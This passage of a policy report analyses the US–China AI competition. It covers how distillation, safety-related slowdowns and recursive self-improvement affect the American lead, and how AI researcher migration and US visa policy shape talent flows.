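Some signs suggest that the defences work. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with hidden reasoning. ByteDance gave up copying voluntarily in July, when its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders. The newsletter compares this to the Soviet Union, which copied American chips exactly and so stayed behind. ByteDance has fallen further behind since the ban, but it can afford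 to because it earns money from other businesses.

### Whether lighter safety duties help China

Chinese developers have almost no binding duties on catastrophic risk, but this explains very little of their progress. Epoch estimates that China trailed the United States by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and for most of that time American developers had no frontier safety law to obey either.

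American companies tested their models voluntarily, which may have delayed their release. The analyst scaling01 thinks the true American lead could be about a month longer than release dates suggest, because more thorough testing delays a model's release but not its development. Lighter duties therefore make Chinese developers look closer than they are. But Chinese developers have to wait for approval of their models' content before release, which offsets some of the advantage.

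Safety work that uses compute can slow development itself. If American developers used 20% of their compute for safety and Chinese developers used none, the American lead would shrink by about one month, according to the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into time. In the same estimate, distillation shortens the lead by six times as much. The American government would therefore lengthen the lead much more by stopping distillation than by removing every safety duty.

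### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the United States leads by seven months and China's pace doesn't change. If American developers stop for two months and then return to their old speed, the lead falls to five months and stays there.

A lasting slowdown shrinks the lead a little every month. If American developers work 20% more slowly, each month they make only as much progress as they used to make in 0.8 months. China then gains 0.2 months on them every month, and would close a seven-month lead in 35 months. The table shows how long other leads would last.

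| Lasting American slowdown | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 months | 70 months | 90 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 35 months | 45 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| 100% (a full stop) | 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 totaled about 7% of a year. If every American developer lost that much time every year, a seven-month lead would last more than eight years.

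Limits on compute delay developers less than one might expect, because each step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. By the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into time, giving up half their compute would cause American developers a one-time delay of about three and a quarter months. Giving up three-quarters would erase nearly their whole lead over China.

On these figures, the United States would still be ahead after a single delay of two or three months, even if its lead is only four months. A complete halt of six months would leave it barely ahead on the middle estimate and behind on the lowest one. Current safety laws cause much shorter delays than either.

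### If a slower leader also slows the follower

If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones probably would too. Suppose half of China's monthly progress depends on new American models and methods. If American developers slowed by 20%, Chinese ones would slow by 10%. China would then gain only 0.1 months on the United States each month, and a seven-month lead would last 70 months. If all of China's progress depended on American work, it would never catch up. The *Economist* compares China in that case to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat even when it slows down.

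Nobody has measured how much of the speed of China's progress depends on the United States. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes half of the gap, but that is different from accounting for half of China's speed.

Any Chinese slowdown would also take time to appear. Chinese developers are seven months behind, so they can still learn a great deal from the American models already on the market. During a two-month American pause, they could keep copying those models at full speed, and the American lead would probably shrink by nearly two months. In a slowdown lasting years, they would run out of things to copy. The argument that China would slow down too is therefore much stronger for a long, mild slowdown than for a short, complete stop.

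Delays before release would threaten the American lead even less. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies keep training at full speed but hold each model back for six more months to test it. Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy each new model, while American developers would keep their real lead and might increase it. Chinese companies could still steal secrets or hire people who know how the unreleased models work, but they would lose their easiest source.

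Public rankings would mislead in that case, because they compare only released models. China would appear to be catching up while American companies had much better unreleased models. A government that relaxed its rules whenever the public gap became too small would relax them even though the real gap was still large. It would need confidential reports on internal models to know the real gap.

If defences against distillation worked completely, the American lead might eventually grow from 6.5 months to 13, but Chinese developers would also depend less on American ones. A 20% American slowdown would use up a 13-month lead in 65 months if China's pace didn't change. A 6.5-month lead would last just as long if China still copied and half of its progress depended on American work, because China would also slow by 10%. The larger lead is clearly better for a single long pause, and it would also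 protect the United States if China turned out to be less dependent than ChinaTalk believes.

### Whether recursive self-improvement makes months decisive

These calculations assume that every month of lead is equally valuable. That would stop being true if AI systems began to do most of the work of building their successors.

Suppose that models above a certain level double the speed of AI research, and that the United States reaches this level seven months before China. In those seven months, American developers make progress that would have taken 14 months at the old rate. Then China speeds up too. It is still seven months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled. If research keeps accelerating, that gap keeps growing.

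A two-month pause would then lose four months of progress at the old rate instead of two. A pause a year earlier would set the United States back just as far, unless it made up the lost time before reaching the threshold. David Sacks's claim that every month counts is therefore much more plausible to someone who expects this kind of acceleration, though that person also has more reason to want time for safety work.

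A larger difference in ability would be decisive only if the leader used it to do something the follower couldn't undo a few months later, such as disabling the follower's data centers or gaining a lasting military advantage. Nobody knows whether seven months would be enough for that.

Self-improvement would probably favour the United States. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees whose number depends on how much compute a country has. With ten times as much compute, American companies could put ten times as many AI workers on AI research, even if Chinese models were just as good. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. Some researchers at Chinese companies also think that self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. In that case,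 China would speed up less than the United States, and the number of months it is behind would grow too.

On the other hand, important AI advances have spread quickly so far. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. More AI researchers would also need more compute for their experiments, so a shortage of chips could limit how much they speed up progress, even in the United States.

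China is also closest to the United States in the skills that AI research needs most. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied more in coding than in any other field, and most AI research is software work. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write code that uses AI chips efficiently. China might therefore reach the point of acceleration sooner than its general scores suggest, although it would have fewer chips to take advantage of it.

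The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the matter. In April, Epoch AI thought AI might already be noticeably speeding up its own development, but not enough to transform it, and expected that to change within a few years. Its index showed no sudden acceleration at that time. The best American score rose by about 9 points in the eight months from August 2025 to April 2026, close to the usual rate of 14 points a year. By September, Dario Amodei and a manager at Google were reporting early signs of self-improvement at their companies.

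American models then pulled further ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. Self-improvement could be the reason, but Chinese developers were also losing access to rented chips and to Claude's reasoning, and American companies were releasing models they had held back in the summer. The self-improvement explanation would be more convincing if the gap kept growing while the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same. The November chip rule will probably change that ratio in 2027, which will make the cause harder to identify.

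## Where AI researchers go

A developer's supply of chips limits how many experiments it can run, but its researchers choose the experiments and interpret the results. Much of what they know isn't in any published paper. Someone who has trained a very large model can recognise the early signs of a run going wrong, and remembers which promising ideas failed when the company tried them at scale. Other developers can get this knowledge by hiring the people who have it.

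Few AI researchers work on frontier models. A June 2026 study from the Hoover Institution counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, of whom only 31 worked on all seven. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that included marketing and design staff. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, most of whom have never worked on a frontier model.

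The number of AI researchers in a country is a poor guide to whether it leads in AI. China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to the data company Digital Science, but its best models are still months behind the leading ones. Nearly half of those researchers are students. Simon (2026) argues in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, that talent gives a country an advantage only when its institutions can turn skills into results. In frontier AI, turning skills into results usually requires a company with a lot of chips.

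A few hundred researchers also cost much less than the compute they need. Paying 300 researchers $2 million a year each would cost a government $600 million a year, about 1.5% of Anthropic's recent annual rate of spending on compute. A small, rich country could afford to hire a frontier team if the team wanted to move there.

### Chinese researchers in the United States

In 2020 the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between America and China, began the best-known study of whether Chinese researchers stay in America. It took a random sample of 175 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and traced the education and employers of their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution.

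Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up the same 100 people six years later. They found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese ones and three elsewhere. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

With a sample of 100, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The study also classifies institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as working for an American institution. But the result fits older data. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who finished an AI doctorate in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to Georgetown University research cited by The New York Times.

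The Paulson Institute repeated its study in 2022, and The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a first degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Share working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Share working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share still in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |
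| Of those at American institutions, share with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | About 35% |

The last row is the source of the common claim that more than a third of top American AI researchers come from China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives the 2022 figure, and Qian puts the 2025 figure at 35.7%. Among authors at American institutions, about as many earned their first degree in China as in the United States.

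NeurIPS authors aren't typical of the people who build frontier models. Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while the leading American companies keep much of their work secret. The table therefore probably exaggerates China's share of the best researchers, and some of the American decline may just reflect researchers who stopped publishing.

### How arrivals can fall while most people stay

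Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. By these figures, about half of the decline since 2017 happened in the last year. The Next Web misreported that share as 80%.

The 89% drop appears to describe net flow, meaning arrivals minus departures, because the full *AI Index* measures migration only that way. The American net gain averaged about 325 people a month at its peak in 2022 and 26 a month in 2025. Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only slightly. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 764 leave, the gain is 236. If 900 arrive and 874 leave, the gain is 26, which is 89% lower, although arrivals have fallen by only a tenth.

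The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI talent outside China, so they may miss much of the movement between China and the United States. The NeurIPS studies are better evidence on that movement, and they suggest that fewer Chinese students now go abroad.

A country can keep nearly all its established foreign AI researchers for years and still run short of younger ones if fewer arrive. Suppose it has 1,000 foreign researchers and loses 2.3% of them a year, the rate that leaves 87% after six years. If 100 new ones arrive each year, the group grows by 77 in the first year. If only 20 arrive, it shrinks by three, even though the researchers already there are as likely to stay as before.

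### What researchers look for

Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, says Chinese researchers come to the United States for higher salaries, far more computing power and the chance to work with other talented people. Companies compete intensely for the best researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A leaked list of researchers in Meta's new "superintelligence lab" described half as being from China.

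Interest in the work matters too. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, an older survey of people with American AI doctorates, found that 83% had stayed to work in the United States. Most respondents said location was critical in choosing a job. Those who stayed also often mentioned the freedom to follow their own research interests and work on interesting technical problems.

Visa problems and politics push researchers away from the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing student visas since 2018, customs officers searching researchers' devices, and prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers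 asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

China has also become more attractive. The Economist interviewed young researchers who had recently returned to China or had moved between China and America. Some still thought the American research environment was better, and some complained of long hours at Chinese companies, but on balance they preferred China for its job market, interesting opportunities and closeness to their families.

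### Whether AI regulation affects their choices

None of these researchers gave AI regulation as a reason for moving. Sheehan and Zhuang don't discuss it as a cause, and CSET doesn't report it among the main considerations. This is only weak evidence that regulation has no effect, because most of the research is older than the frontier laws. But if rules on frontier models were already driving researchers abroad, someone would probably have mentioned it.

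The migration data don't suggest that regulation drives AI researchers away either. In 2025 the eight EU countries that Stanford HAI covers had a combined net loss of about one AI author or inventor a month. Canada, which has no frontier safety law, lost seven a month, and Singapore, which has only voluntary guidance, lost between two and three. The US net gain fell by 80% in a year when the federal government was loosening AI policy and tightening immigration, before California's SB 53 took effect. These countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't rule out a small effect.

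A safety law would affect an individual researcher's life much less than a visa refusal would. The company would do the paperwork, and most of its researchers would carry on with the same projects. A law that stopped training runs might affect them more, because people who want to work on the most advanced models could look for somewhere that still allowed those runs.

Some researchers prefer a more careful employer. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, resigned because he thought the company was putting new products ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic. Amodei's claim that safety practices help Anthropic recruit is therefore plausible. But Leike moved between two US companies, so his case doesn't show whether researchers would move to another country for the same reason.

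Founders may care more about regulation than employees do, because they have to pay for compliance. In 2025 investors funded 1,953 new AI companies in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, according to Fortune (2026). No American law on frontier AI was in force yet, so this number isn't evidence of how founders respond to one.

### American visa policy

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new petitions for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire foreign professionals. The usual charges are $2,000 to $5,000, according to Mint's *US midterm election 2026 results* (2026). The fee applied mainly to people outside the country, so a foreign Stanford graduate who changed to H-1B status without leaving could generally avoid it.

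Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. On June 8, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax the president had no power to impose. The government kept collecting the fee until July 24, when an appeals court refused to leave it in force during the appeal, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). On September 30, a California judge ruled that the agencies had also failed to follow the required procedure, and the government appealed that decision too, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection*.

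In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a new fee of $103,265 on petitions that count towards the yearly H-1B limit. The fee was still a proposal as of November 13, according to Pabian Law (2026). The new Democratic Congress could try to pass a bill blocking such fees, but Trump could veto it.

A $100,000 fee wouldn't stop a frontier developer from hiring abroad. If Anthropic hired 1,000 people from abroad, it would pay $100 million, about 1% of what it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up would find the fee much harder to afford. Under the original rule, a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher from abroad at $70,000 a year would have paid more for the visa than for the researcher's first-year salary. The main damage to frontier AI might therefore come later, because some people would never have trained in America.

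Rules on student visas could matter more, because many researchers first arrive as students. A July 2026 rule would have admitted foreign students for at most four years at a time, but American doctorates often take five or six. A Massachusetts court struck it down on November 16, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*.

Researchers who want to settle face other obstacles. In the autumn the Labor Department suspended Microsoft and seven other companies from a programme that is a major step towards green cards for their foreign workers. Courts have stopped the visa fee and the student rule for now, but a student choosing a doctoral programme has to guess what the rules will be in six years.

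### Recruitment by other countries

China has paid scientists to return since it launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008, and cities such as Shenzhen run their own schemes, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. A newer programme, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share back in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. It isn't clear how much of that rise the payments caused.

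In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign science and technology graduates apply without an employer's invitation. The people China is most likely to attract are its own citizens abroad, who don't need a visa to return. There is little sign so far that the visa has brought in frontier researchers from other countries.

China also tries to keep its AI researchers and entrepreneurs from leaving. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading ones to avoid travelling to the United States. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits may keep people in China, but they give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return, since they might not be able to leave again. The exit ban on Manus's founders made that risk very public.

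The Gulf states, Britain and the EU have all tried to attract researchers. The United Arab Emirates offers ten-year residence permits and has built a graduate university devoted to AI. In 2025 Britain announced a £54 million fund to bring in researchers, and the EU set aside €500 million to attract scientists.

| Country or region | Average monthly net flow of AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 |
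|---|---|---|
| United States | +26 | 1,810 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 | 230 |
| Saudi Arabia | +3.1 | 10 |
| United Arab Emirates | +2.6 | 28 |
| Germany | −2.4 | 210 |
| France | +0.1 | 103 |

The flows come from Stanford HAI and the author counts from The Economist. Britain gained about 62 people over the year and the UAE about 31. The Gulf gains are large for such small research communities, but neither country has close to the research staff of a frontier developer. The British and European schemes are too new for these figures to show whether they work.

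### Whether returnees will close China's gap

The two returnees mentioned most often are Yang Zhilin and Yao Shunyu. Yao left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Yang earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, went back to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which made Kimi K3. He is one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Of the other nine, one founded a company, two took senior positions at large technology companies and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. The count of ten out of 100 understates the importance of people like these.

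But the rise in returnees from 12% to 28% probably overstates the trend. The Economist drew new samples of conference authors, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people. Suppose 80 of 100 Chinese researchers with foreign doctorates work in America and 20 have gone back to China. If half of the 80 join secretive companies and stop publishing, a conference sample would include 40 in America and 20 in China, so a third would appear to have returned when only a fifth had.

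DeepSeek shows how much a Chinese developer can do with people who never left China. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover study could trace, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Eighty had spent time at an American institution, and most of those were in China by 2026. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", which the Hoover figures don't support for the company as a whole.

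Sheehan and Zhuang's method measures retention better than Hoover's because it starts with people in the United States, before anyone knows who will leave. Hoover concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave, but it studied a Chinese company's authors. That sample naturally includes many people who went back to China, and it leaves out everyone who stayed in America and joined Google.

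Qian thinks Chinese developers will struggle to attract many more people from America. She estimates that they pay roughly an eighth of what American developers do, though she gives no separate figures for Moonshot. A shortage of chips also leaves their researchers less free to test new ideas. But a few outstanding people could change the direction of a company like DeepSeek, which has a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and those who want to lead a team or live near their families may accept much lower pay.

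Returnees can save a developer months by telling it which methods work and which to avoid. That advantage fades as American developers discover new methods, so China would need a steady supply of people who had recently worked at leading American developers. Chinese companies would also have to test the returnees' knowledge with far fewer chips than American developers have. Since China already has more researchers than the United States and still trails, a few dozen more returnees might narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it. A large return of researchers would threaten the American lead more if Washington also let China buy or rent the chips they need.
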